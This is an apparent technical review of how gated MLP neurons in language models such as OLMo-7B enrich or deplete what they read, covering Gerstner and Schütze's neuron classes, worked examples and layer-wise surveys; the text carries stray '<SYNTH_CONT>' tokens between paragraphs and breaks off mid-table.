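A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction. For example, a neuron with $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{in}} = (0, 1)$ and $w_{\text{out}} = (0.2, 0)$ adds 0.70 to "review" at (2, 2) and subtracts 0.70 at (2, −2). When there is evidence for "review", the neuron strengthens it if a verb is likely and weakens it if a verb is unlikely, so neither "enrichment" nor "depletion" fits it in general. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction roughly orthogonal to both directions it reads. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the other five classes input manipulators.

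The classes also differ in how a neuron responds to extra evidence for a single token. When the stream again moves by $\varepsilon u_t$ towards token $t$, both readings can change, and if the gate is well open, the neuron's direct effect on $t$ changes by about

$$\Delta\delta_t \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)}{s}\Big[\,g\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot u_t) + h\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot u_t)\Big]$$

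The term with $w_{\text{in}}$ is the ungated formula multiplied by the gate reading. The term with $w_{\text{gate}}$ is new, because the token can also affect the neuron by opening the gate. If $u_t$ lies along the direction that the neuron changes, the gate term nearly vanishes for a conditional neuron, leaving only the input term. For a proportional change neuron, only the gate term remains, and its sign depends on $h$. An unconditional neuron has both terms, and the two are equal when its gate and input vectors coincide, as expected for a quadratic effect.

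Shabalin and Piotrowski use the same gradient but treat each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the two readings have similar magnitudes and the gate is open, a positive activation responds most to movement along $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and a negative one to movement along $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, up to sign. The average over 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly matched this prediction.

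In this description, a perfect conditional enrichment neuron with gate and input vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 between the direction it detects and the direction it writes, for both signs of activation. If its gate and output vectors point the same way, a perfect proportional change neuron has a cosine of 0.71 for positive activations and −0.71 for negative ones, so it becomes one enriching and one depleting feature. The boundary between the classes therefore depends partly on whether the gate counts as part of what the neuron detects or as a condition on detecting it.

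### Typical and atypical neurons

The six classes don't depend on the third cosine, the one between the gate and input vectors. In perfect cases, the other two cosines determine it. For example, if the gate and input vectors both lie along the output vector, they also lie along each other. Real neurons are rarely perfect cases, so the third cosine can differ from the value the other two imply. When it does, Gerstner and Schütze label the neuron atypical.

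Unconditional enrichment and depletion neurons are typical if the absolute cosine similarity between their gate and input vectors is above 0.5, while conditional neurons and proportional change neurons are typical if it is below 0.5. Orthogonal output neurons have no atypical variant, because their definition doesn't constrain how the gate and input vectors relate.

Atypical neurons are rare among the conditional classes, but in OLMo-7B they make up 840 of the 1,107 unconditional neurons, so most unconditional neurons in that model don't have the single reading direction of the example. The paper's illustration is a neuron whose gate and input vectors are perpendicular, with the output vector halfway between them. The output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so the neuron counts as unconditional enrichment.

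To see what such a neuron does, let the gate vector be (1, 0), the input vector (0, 1) and the output vector a multiple of (1, 1). Call the stream's component along the diagonal $t$ and its component perpendicular to the diagonal $q$. While the gate is well open, the activation is approximately

$$g\,h = \frac{t^2 - q^2}{2}$$

Along the diagonal, the neuron has the one-sided, roughly quadratic effect expected of an unconditional neuron, but at half the strength. $q$, which measures how much the two readings differ, reduces this effect. If $q$ is larger than $t$, the activation becomes negative and the neuron weakens the diagonal direction. So an atypical unconditional neuron does have a second condition, that its two readings agree.

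In an atypical conditional neuron, by contrast, the gate vector is far enough from the output vector to count as a separate condition, but close to the input vector. Evidence that raises the input reading therefore also changes the gate reading, which makes the effect more one-sided.

### Where the cutoff falls

A neuron with a gate–output cosine of 0.49 counts as conditional and one with 0.51 as unconditional, although the two would behave almost identically. One of the paper's examples, a neuron that promotes "these" when the stream contains predictions such as "today", has a cosine of −0.4992 and so narrowly counts as conditional depletion. Gerstner and Schütze call the cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". In their plots of every neuron's three cosines, the orthogonal output neurons often belong to clusters centred above or below the origin, so the cutoff divides continuous clusters.

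Partial overlap between the gate vector and the "review" direction has a noticeable effect well before the cutoff. If the example depletion neuron has a gate vector of length 1 whose cosine with "review" is 0.4, and which otherwise points along the verb axis, the neuron still counts as conditional. It subtracts 0.98 from "review" at (2, 2), but it still subtracts 0.22 at (2, 0), where there is no evidence for a verb. Its effect is also no longer symmetric, since it adds only 0.30 at (−2, 2). For such a neuron, "conditional" means that the second direction makes a large difference to the effect, though some effect remains without it.

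The label also doesn't guarantee that the condition has a different meaning, because two perpendicular vectors can both test for the same concept (double checking). Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this is one reason conditional neurons are so much more common than unconditional ones.

### Three meanings of "unconditional"

In the class names, "unconditional" means that a neuron's gate vector lies roughly along the direction that the neuron changes. The term describes the weights, not an average or constant effect.

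An average effect is what remains after pooling a neuron's effects over all text, and the class doesn't determine it. Suppose the states (2, 2) and (−2, 2) are equally common and no others occur. The conditional depletion neuron then changes "review" by −0.70 half of the time and by +0.70 the other half, for an average of zero. The unconditional one averages −0.40. With different text the averages would be different, and a conditional neuron whose gate is usually open when "review" is likely could have the larger one. (Estimating such averages for real neurons takes activations as well as weights.)

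How often the gate is open also varies systematically between neurons. In their GLUScope paper, Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between a neuron's input–output cosine and how often its gate is positive. Neurons towards the depletion end therefore tend to have open gates more often. The class labels don't indicate this frequency, so "conditional" doesn't mean "rarely active".

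A constant effect is the same at every position. Its simplest source is a bias, a learned constant that some models add to a layer's output or to a neuron's readings. Gerstner and Schütze ignore biases in their definitions, and OLMo has none. A neuron without biases can still write nearly the same vector at every position if both of its reading vectors detect directions that are present everywhere with about the same strength. Such a neuron could belong to any of the six classes.

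If only the gate reads a constant direction, the class name "conditional" is misleading. Suppose the second axis of the example stood for something always present at a strength of 2, instead of for "verb expected". The neuron with the gate (0, 1) would then remove 35% of the "review" component at every position in every text. This is unconditional depletion in the everyday sense, but the neuron is classed as conditional because its gate is perpendicular to the direction it weakens. The amount it removes would still vary with the context, since it writes nothing where the stream has no "review" component.

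## Do conditional and unconditional neurons behave differently on real text?

The class labels come from weights alone. If they predict behaviour on text, a conditional neuron should act only when a second kind of evidence is present, and about equally in both directions, while an unconditional neuron should act mostly in one direction. Gerstner and Schütze examined six OLMo-7B neurons on text, one from each class. The expected difference hardly shows in these six.

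### Six neurons and 20 million tokens

They first narrowed the model's 352,256 neurons to about 1,700 that each affect a small set of tokens. To find these, they computed the kurtosis of the cosines between each neuron's output vector and the unembedding vectors, which is high when a few cosines are large and the rest are tiny. They then took the neuron with the highest kurtosis from each class except orthogonal output, where they took the clearest of the neurons that their weight-based rule labelled as suppressing tokens.

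This makes the neurons easy to interpret, but also unusual. Only 62 of the 122,347 conditional enrichment neurons passed the filter, and all six chosen neurons are in the last four of the model's 32 layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking, and that their interpretations may not apply to earlier layers or to neurons that serve several concepts.

They recorded where each neuron reached its most extreme activations in about 20 million tokens from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. The version of this sample that Gerstner and Schütze released with GLUScope has 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each.

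The table gives the three cosines of each neuron. The name 28.4737 means neuron 4737 in layer 28, counting both from zero. Reversing the signs of a neuron's input and output weights changes nothing, so the table orients every neuron such that a positive activation promotes the listed token. (The 2025 paper prints the "again" and "when" neurons the other way round.)

| Neuron | Token | Class | Input–output | Gate–output | Gate–input |
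|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | unconditional enrichment | 0.7060 | 0.5048 | 0.5290 |
| 28.9766 | well | conditional enrichment | 0.5982 | 0.4119 | 0.4764 |
| 31.9634 | again | unconditional depletion | −0.8542 | −0.7218 | 0.7164 |
| 29.10900 | these | conditional depletion | −0.5775 | −0.4992 | 0.4988 |
| 30.10972 | when | proportional change | −0.4182 | −0.5814 | 0.4543 |
| 29.4180 | there | orthogonal output | 0.0669 | −0.4057 | −0.0272 |

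The next table shows the strongest activation of each sign, and where in the text it occurred.

| Token | Strongest promotion | Where | Strongest suppression | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| review | 13.75 | line break after an e-book's description, before "Reviews" | −2.25 | "at the bottom of this", before "post" |
| well | 18.63 | "Oh", before ", well" | −3.66 | "understand them more", before "fully" |
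| again | 3.48 | "where the door", before "often" | −5.12 | end of a sentence, before "Meanwhile" |
| these | 12.79 | "at the drop of a hat", before a full stop | −2.18 | a French phrase about a dress, before "le" |
| when | 6.14 | "on multiple webpages at", before "as soon as" | −2.67 | end of a sentence, before "You" |
| there | 14.41 | "here or", before "there" | −2.31 | "issued or paid there", before "for" |

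### "Review" and "well"

All three weight vectors of the "review" neuron point roughly towards "review" and its variants. The neuron fires when the residual stream already favours "review" and adds more of that direction. It activates most strongly where a heading such as "Reviews" is the obvious continuation.

The top tokens of the "well" neuron's gate vector are again forms of "well", even though the neuron counts as conditional and its gate should therefore test for something else. "Far" and "high" are at the opposite end of the list. The neuron fires strongly when the gate and the input both detect evidence for "well", and then adds more of that evidence. On text, it seems to behave like the "review" neuron, but for a different word.

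The peaks in the second table allow a rough check of this impression. If the gate of the "well" neuron tested a separate condition, the neuron should suppress "well" about as strongly as it promotes it, because an open gate lets both signs of the input through. But its strongest promotion is 5.1 times its strongest suppression, which makes it nearly as one-sided as the unconditional "review" neuron, whose ratio is 6.1. The conditional "these" neuron has a ratio of 5.9. The least one-sided of the six neurons is the one for "again", which is unconditional and by its label should be the most one-sided. The peaks suggest the opposite of what the labels imply, though they are only the most extreme of 20 million activations.

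A neuron can also activate most strongly where the token it promotes doesn't come next. At "Oh", the neuron promotes "well", but the next token is a comma, followed by "well". The "these" neuron activates most strongly before a full stop. The "when" neuron does so in what seems to be a machine-made paraphrase. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the original said "at once" and that software replaced "once" with a supposed synonym, "as soon as". They found "at when" in another paraphrase of the same text, and many of the neuron's largest activations are on "at" where "at once" would fit, so the model may have learned this pattern from low-quality text.

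### "These" and the cutoff

The "these" neuron is the depletion neuron described earlier, which promotes "these" when the stream predicts words like "today". Its gate vector has "today" and "nowadays" at one end of the token list and "these" at the other, and its input vector also points away from "these". It activates most strongly in a sentence about social media tools that come and go, where "these days" would fit.

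The "these" neuron has a gate–output cosine of −0.4992, just below the 0.5 cutoff in absolute value, and the "review" neuron is just above it at 0.5048. Their gates lie 60.1 and 59.7 degrees, respectively, from the lines of their output vectors. A cutoff of 0.51 would make both neurons conditional, and 0.49 would make both unconditional. At 0.4, the "well" neuron would be unconditional too. Only the "again" neuron is far from the boundary, and it stays unconditional for any cutoff up to 0.72.

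### Double checking

In the "well" and "these" neurons, the gate and input vectors differ but detect much the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Even perpendicular vectors can both be similar to the same token's direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1).

Reading twice makes detection more precise. Suppose the gate and input vectors are both (1, 0). The neuron then adds its output vector whenever the first coordinate of the stream is positive, which is half of the plane. That half includes (1, −5), a state that points away from the token. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the input vector is (0, 1), both coordinates have to be positive, which leaves one quadrant. (This ignores the small activations that come from negative gate readings.)

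The paper's account of the quadrant leaves out a drawback of the double-checking neuron, which is still active at (1, −5). Its gate is open and its input reading is −5, so its activation is 0.73 × (−5), or about −3.7. It therefore subtracts its output vector, the opposite of what it does when the two checks agree.

In one of the paper's briefer examples, neuron 25.8607, a proportional change neuron, activates on "Paris", and all three of its weight vectors relate to cities. When the gate vector detects a city but the input vector doesn't, the neuron seems to promote related things that aren't cities, such as national governments. That would make sense in a news text where "Paris" means the French government.

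The amount of narrowing depends on the angle θ between the two reading vectors. If the stream were equally likely to point in any direction, both readings would be positive in (180° − θ)/360° of cases, compared with 50% for a single reading. This share is 34% for "review", 33% for "well" and "these", and 25% for "there". By this measure, the unconditional "review" neuron double-checks about as much as the two conditional ones.

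Of the six neurons, only the "there" neuron has reading vectors that are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03. Its gate vector favours "here" and "therein", and its input vector favours "here" and "in". Gerstner and Schütze interpret both as signs that the text expects a complement of place. The neuron is the clearest case of double checking among the six, and it belongs to neither conditional class.

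### How far do the labels matter?

Gerstner and Schütze say that conditional neurons often behave much like their unconditional counterparts, and give the arbitrary cutoff and double checking as reasons. This is true of the neurons they show, but two borderline neurons aren't enough to support "often". The "well" and "these" neurons have gate–output cosines of 0.41 and 0.50 in absolute value, while the median over all neurons is close to zero in most layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the model whose layers the paper describes in most detail. A typical conditional neuron therefore probably has a gate–output cosine much closer to zero than either example.

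A conditional neuron's gate may still respond to the same concept as its input vector. One example in the appendix is neuron 24.4880, a conditional enrichment neuron that activates on "Philippines". The top four tokens of all three weight vectors relate to the Philippines, even though the gate vector is not very similar to the other two.

Other neurons in the appendix look more like textbook conditions. In neuron 25.10496, also a conditional enrichment neuron, the input and output vectors correspond to tokens that start with "v", while the gate reacts to endings that could complete such words, as in "vantage" and "vintage". In neuron 31.2135, the input and output vectors correspond mostly to Chinese and Japanese characters, and the gate reacts to single letters and symbols as opposed to some English words. Gerstner and Schütze guess that this neuron helps choose the right script once the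 text isn't English. It would be a good example of conditional enrichment, but its input–output cosine is too low, so it counts as an orthogonal output neuron.

They describe most of these readings as "quick and dirty", and chose neurons that stood out as interesting. So the appendix shows that separate conditions are plausible, but not how common they are. To find out, one would have to take many ordinary conditional neurons and, among texts where the input direction is present, compare those where the gate is open with those where it is closed.

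### The "again" neuron, step by step

The "again" neuron is the only clearly unconditional neuron of the six. Its output vector points towards "again", and both of its reading vectors point towards "minus again". From the weights, one would expect it to restore "again" whenever something has suppressed it. The cosine between the reading vectors is 0.72, so the two readings should usually have the same sign.

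On text they usually don't. Gerstner and Schütze counted the sign combinations with GLUScope:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Share of positions | Effect on "again" | Peak activation | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against "again" | for "again" | 67.7% | lowers it | −5.12 | before "meanwhile", "instead", "later" |
| against "again" | against "again" | under 15% | raises it | 3.48 | no visible pattern |
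| for "again" | for "again" | 17.3% | raises it a little | 1.58 | often where "again" fits, as after "once" |
| for "again" | against "again" | under 15% | lowers it a little | – | no visible pattern |

(The second and fourth rows together make up the remaining 15%.)

In the most common case, the gate reading is positive, say 1.5, because the gate detects evidence against "again", and the input reading is negative, say −3, because the input detects evidence for it. Swish(1.5) is 1.23, so the activation is 1.23 × −3 ≈ −3.7, and the neuron subtracts "again". The strongest examples are often on punctuation, where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Words like these can occur in the same places as "again", so Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the model from also predicting "again" there.

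The stream can hold evidence for and against the same word because the two reading vectors are 44 degrees apart, which leaves some directions in which one reading is positive and the other negative. If the stream pointed in random directions, the readings would have opposite signs about 25% of the time, but they actually do at least 67.7% of the time. Some component that is present at most positions may raise the gate reading and lower the input reading, though nobody seems to have checked this for the neuron.

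When both readings are positive, the neuron adds "again", which is the restoring behaviour expected from the weights. For example, a gate reading of 1.5 and an input reading of 2 give an activation of 2.5. But the strongest example of this case is on "door" before "often", and the next strongest is on the last piece of "volcanoes" before "body". There is no obvious reason to add "again" in either place. If the neuron is undoing accidental interference from unrelated concepts, as proposed, that would explain the lack of a pattern, but so would many other things.

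The third case depends on Swish dipping below zero for negative inputs. After the word "once", the stream already favours "again", a common next word, so both readings are negative. If the gate reading is −1, Swish returns −0.27, and an input reading of −4 then gives an activation of +1.1. The neuron therefore adds "again" to the stream, even though it is labelled a depletion neuron.

This happens only in a narrow range of gate readings. The neuron can help "again" when the gate reading indicates that it is moderately likely, but when the evidence is very strong, Swish returns to nearly zero and the neuron has almost no effect. The paper describes "again" as weakly present in these cases, which fits the gate reading better than the input reading. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the peak activation of 1.58 requires an input reading with a magnitude of at least 5.7.

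These are the neuron's most readable activations, but an ordinary search for the largest positive and negative values would have missed them because 1.58 is well below both 3.48 and 5.12. Although this is classed as a depletion neuron, it strengthens what its input vector detects at 17% or more of positions, so we can infer little about its behavior from the class label alone. These observations only describe when the neuron fires. Setting its negative gate values to zero on phrases like "once again" would show whether the model needs this strengthening.

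### Experiments on the sign

In other models, *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* showed that removing negative gate readings in about 1% of neurons harms grammar. To test whether the model had simply got worse at everything, Kong and colleagues built a second damaged model with the same overall loss of predictive quality, by removing the negative gate readings of the neurons whose readings were closest to a bell curve. This took far more neurons, roughly 20% per layer in Qwen3 8B, 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral 7B.

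The small group of unusual neurons mattered most for telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, while the large group hardly mattered. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning with Llama, the large group mattered more, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Removing the large group's negative gate readings raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the small group. This makes it hard to dismiss negative gate readings as a side effect of a smooth activation function.

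These experiments only partly support the explanation of "again", because they show that models use the mechanism but not that the "again" neuron does. In Llama, the extra damage affected determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, but not adverbs such as "again". The effects were also strongest in early layers, while the "again" neuron is in the last layer.

The other sign is whether a neuron's output vector points with or against its input vector. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained small ungated models and found that this sign settles within the first few percent of training. It did not form when they trained on the same tokens in scrambled order. Flipping the output vectors that point against their input vectors moved the model's predictions towards common tokens. So the model learns the sign from language and then relies on it, at least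 in models of up to 405 million parameters.

Oh and colleagues warn that if a neuron's gate is mostly closed, its value can be negative on average, so the neuron's sign on real text can differ from the sign its weights suggest. The "again" neuron's gate is open at more than two thirds of positions, so the label "depletion" describes it most of the time. The gates of enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B tend to be open less often, so this problem probably affects them more.

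### One neuron, two poles

If a neuron's positive and negative activations do different things, they can be studied as separate units. Cammarata did this for Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), calling each sign a "pole" of the neuron. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Under this approach, the "again" neuron can have separate descriptions for raising and lowering the word.

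Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review.

Poles are also coarser than the four sign combinations. The positive pole of the "again" neuron contains both unreadable activations on words like "door" and readable ones on "once". The readable activations are weaker, so someone who looked only at the pole's strongest activations would call it unexplained. They also fall in the range where the estimate is least certain.

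*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports looking at large negative activations as well as large positive ones. It also suggests that a push of 1.58 might not matter much, but we can't assume the 92.2% figure holds for OLMo-7B. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and found that dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, had to keep a much larger share of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%.

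A small average loss can also hide damage to a specific ability, as the grammar experiments show. The two results are compatible if most weak activations are dispensable but those of a few neurons are important.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it writes the reverse of its output vector. The tokens it promotes are therefore at the bottom of the vector's token list, which is why the sign of the activation has to be checked before reading the list. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John" either.

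This neuron detects two things but writes only one. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If that holds widely, a neuron that fires for "review" will seldom also contribute an unrelated concept, which makes single-token explanations like those for "review" and "well" more believable than the mixed token lists of many neurons would suggest.

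## In which layers do enrichment and depletion occur, and does the type of model matter?

In gated models, neurons that strengthen what they read are most common before the middle of the network, and neurons that weaken it become more common towards the end. Studies of older, ungated models reported weakening neurons mainly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze took this as evidence that the two kinds of model are structured quite differently inside. But the older studies measured different things, and a more recent study makes the contrast look less clear.

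### The survey of 12 gated models

Gerstner and Schütze computed the weight cosines of every neuron in 12 models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Yi and Gemma families, including Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The computation takes less than a minute per model because it needs no text.

Across the models, the median input–output cosine peaks in the early-middle layers and falls below zero near the final layer, so more than half of the neurons in those late layers have output vectors that point at least slightly against their input vectors. Relatively few of them count as depletion neurons, which must have a cosine below −0.5.

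The survey covers Llama-3.2-3B in most detail. This model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. A quarter of its neurons write at least partly along a direction they read, so they belong to one of the five classes other than orthogonal output. Over 80% of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons, which make up about a fifth of all neurons in the model. In layers 7 to 11, up to half of the neurons write at least partly along a direction they read. The late layers have fewer such neurons, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons. In layers 25 to 27, a separate cluster of neurons appears close to unconditional depletion.

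The class totals differ between models. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, and 35% are conditional enrichment neurons. Enrichment neurons outnumber depletion neurons by about nine to one, so a model can shift towards depletion in its final layers and still have far more enrichment neurons overall.

Some layers don't follow this pattern. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, but the next layers have almost none. They reappear in layers 11 to 17 of 32, where they make up around 25% of each layer. The OLMo models also have many conditional enrichment neurons from the first layer on. In some models, a cluster of neurons close to conditional enrichment appears again in the last layer.

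In the OLMo models, conditional depletion neurons tend to appear in the middle-to-late layers, just after the layers where conditional enrichment neurons are concentrated. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion peaks in layer 9 of 16, where it accounts for 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons (17%). Unconditional depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers.

### Why cosines near 1 are almost absent

A perfect conditional enrichment neuron would have an input–output cosine of 1 and a gate–output cosine of 0, and hardly any neuron comes close. In most neurons the gate and input vectors are roughly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem limits the other two cosines:

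$$\cos^2(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}}) + \cos^2(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}}) \le 1$$

In a plot of one cosine against the other, every neuron must lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. Perfect cases would lie on the circle, but the large enrichment cluster is well inside it. For example, if a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, only 40% of its output vector's squared length is in the plane of its two reading vectors, and the other 60% is in directions the neuron doesn't read.

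Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that these neurons add related information, as in their example of "Ireland" and "Dublin".

A neuron that detects and writes the same concept can have an input–output cosine below 1. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and another common concept, B, has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with the reading vector (1, 0) would also respond to B. To detect A and ignore B, it needs a reading vector perpendicular to B, such as (0.8, −0.6). If it then writes A, its cosine is 0.8, and if it writes "minus A", its cosine is −0.8. This kind of overlap should be very common in models because of superposition.

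Double checking has a similar effect, because it leaves each reading vector only partly aligned with the concept.

These effects may contribute to the limit of about ±0.8 in GPT-2 and Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't fully understand this limit.

### Neurons that fire very often in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues also report, without explaining it, that a neuron's activation frequency (the share of positions where its activation is above zero) is strongly related to the cosine between its input and output vectors. This holds in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions.

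Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network (the first six of 24 layers in GPT-2 medium). They have no clear counterparts in models that differ only in their random starting weights. The neurons that do have counterparts tend to fire rarely and to be easier to interpret.

A large positive bias makes a neuron activate on almost every input. Suppose such a neuron has a bias of 4, an input vector of length 1, and an output vector equal to −0.2 times the input vector. This example ignores normalisation and treats GELU as ReLU. If the residual stream's component along the input vector is 3, the activation is 7 and the neuron subtracts 1.4, leaving 1.6. If the component is −3, the activation is 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.2, leaving −3.2.

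The gap between the two cases shrinks from 6 to 4.8. The neuron thus shifts the component by a constant and reduces all differences along that direction by 20%. It does this at nearly every position, whether or not a particular concept is present. The depletion neuron in the "review" example instead responds to specific evidence for one word.

In both GPT-2 and the gated model OLMo-7B, neurons whose output vectors point against their input vectors tend to be switched on more often. In OLMo-7B, this appears as a negative correlation between a neuron's cosine and how often its gate is open. The code that Gerstner and Schütze published computes this correlation for one layer at a time, with layer 15 of 32 as the example, so it can't be a by-product of both quantities changing with depth.

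### Token detectors in OPT

More evidence of early weakening comes from OPT, a family of ungated models that Meta released in 2022. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is exactly zero unless the neuron is active. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied versions with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and looked for neurons that are active if and only if the current input token is one of a few specific tokens, regardless of the earlier context.

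The search had three steps:

1. Keep only neurons for which between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of all activations.
2. For each of these neurons, list the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Keep the neuron if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

The second step excludes neurons that respond to a word only in some contexts, and the third excludes neurons that also respond to many other things. In the largest model, 5,351 of more than two million neurons passed. Each usually detects variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

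Voita and colleagues then compared each neuron's output vector with the vocabulary to see which tokens it most promotes and which it most suppresses. Earlier work had mostly examined the promoted tokens. One neuron in layer 5 of the largest model detects "weather". It promotes plausible next words, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself. Another neuron, in layer 10, detects "school", promotes "district" and suppresses "school".

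Over 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them. About half would do so if their output vectors were unrelated to the triggers. The triggers aren't always at the very bottom of the list, so the suppression is often weaker than in these examples.

These neurons probably deplete their trigger tokens, as the earlier formula for single tokens defines depletion. But Voita and colleagues identified the triggers from activations and didn't compare input and output weights. A detector's input vector could include many other directions, so its input–output cosine might still be close to zero.

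### Current tokens and predicted tokens

In "the weather forecast", the residual stream at "weather" has to change from representing that word to representing a prediction of the next word, such as "forecast". A neuron there can write "minus weather", which removes a record of the input, or "minus forecast", which lowers a prediction.

Token lists don't always distinguish these two cases. OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so "weather" has the same vector as an input word and as a possible next word. To know which one a neuron is suppressing, one has to look at when it fires. In OPT both effects are useful, because any of the "weather" vector left in the residual stream at the end would raise the score for repeating "weather" immediately.

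Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the current word, rather than leaving it to be obscured by what later layers add. The neurons that do this use the same output vector to add candidates for the next word. Some attention heads also erase information.

Some early neurons in OLMo-7B seem to do the opposite. Several other neurons in layer 4, like the "Thailand" neuron described earlier, strengthen the most recent input word. One activates on "Italy", has "Italy" and "Rome" among the top tokens of both reading vectors, and writes "Italy". Another activates on "Egypt", has "Egypt" in the token lists of all three weight vectors, and also promotes "ian", which would complete "Egyptian".

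This isn't a fair comparison of the two architectures, because Gerstner and Schütze often picked these neurons for their strong responses to a name, while the OPT neurons are a small group that passed a strict test for ignoring context. A model could easily contain both kinds, with some neurons developing the meaning of "Italy" and others removing the bare identity of the word.

### Does the gate make the difference?

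Neither of the older results shows that weakening neurons become rarer towards the end of an ungated model. The GPT-2 result is about neurons that fire very often, and Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors only in the lower half of each model. The older models also differ from the newer ones in ways other than the gate. For example, GPT-2 and OPT have biases, use layer normalisation and were trained on different data.

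Oh and colleagues trained ungated models and measured, at every depth, whether neurons write along or against the direction that activates them. In three training runs of the largest model (405 million parameters), 83.2% of neurons write against it, compared with half before training. Among the 16 most strongly paired neurons in each layer, the share is 98.5%. These strong pairs are most opposed in the middle of the network and less so towards both ends, so an early peak isn't a general property of ungated models.

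One experiment tested whether training had paired the input and output vectors of a trained layer by keeping all the vectors but shuffling which belonged together. Each pairing was scored by how symmetric the layer's response was to a small change in the residual stream. The real pairing scored higher than every shuffled one.

Their results also suggest that single neurons give an incomplete picture of depletion. From the fifth to the twenty-first layer of the 405-million-parameter model, over nine tenths of the symmetric part of this response, measured by squared size, opposes the change, compared with half for shuffled pairs. But neurons weakening their own input directions account for only about a third of the symmetry. The rest comes from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, which a survey of each neuron's own cosines can't detect.

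The studies compare as follows:

| Models | What the study measured | Where neurons write against what they read |
|---|---|---|
| 12 gated models (Gerstner and Schütze) | weights of all neurons | last few layers, and the middle-to-late layers of some models |
| GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, ungated (Gurnee and colleagues) | weights and activation frequency | mostly the first quarter, among neurons that fire very often |
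| OPT, ungated (Voita and colleagues) | trigger tokens and output weights | lower half, the only part searched for token detectors |
| models up to 405M, ungated (Oh and colleagues) | average response to text and output weights | throughout, most strongly in the middle |
| OLMo-1B, gated (Oh and colleagues) | the same, for the 16 strongest pairs per layer | nearly throughout, but not in the last layer |

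The last row is surprising because it is almost the reverse of the pattern in the weight survey, which includes OLMo-1B among its 12 models. In that survey, the gated models look enriching in the early-middle layers and lean towards depletion at the end. In the measurements by Oh and colleagues, the strongest pairs in OLMo-1B are opposed through most of the network and strengthen what they read only in the last layer.

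Part of the explanation may be that 16 neurons are a tiny share of the 8,192 in each layer. The two methods also treat the gate differently. The weight survey gives the sign of the effect when the gate is open, while Oh and colleagues average the neuron's response over real text, where a mostly closed gate can reverse the sign.

Take an enrichment neuron whose gate reading is −1 at 95% of positions and 2 at the other 5%. Swish returns −0.27 and 1.76 in these cases, so its average is

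$$0.95 \times (-0.27) + 0.05 \times 1.76 \approx -0.17$$

If the neuron's gate and output vectors are perpendicular, Oh and colleagues' method would label it as opposed, even though its largest writes strengthen what it reads. The method would also label a depletion neuron as opposed if its gate is usually open, and that label would be accurate.

The correlation in OLMo-7B makes this explanation plausible. If it is right, gated and ungated models might be more alike in their average response than in their weights. This remains a hypothesis, because the correlation doesn't show how negative the closed gates of typical enrichment neurons are. The sign with an open gate is more informative about a neuron's rare but large effects, while the average response describes what a small change in the residual stream usually does.

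### Do stages of inference explain the pattern?

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment and late depletion belong to different stages of processing. They take the stages from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who proposed four of them:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
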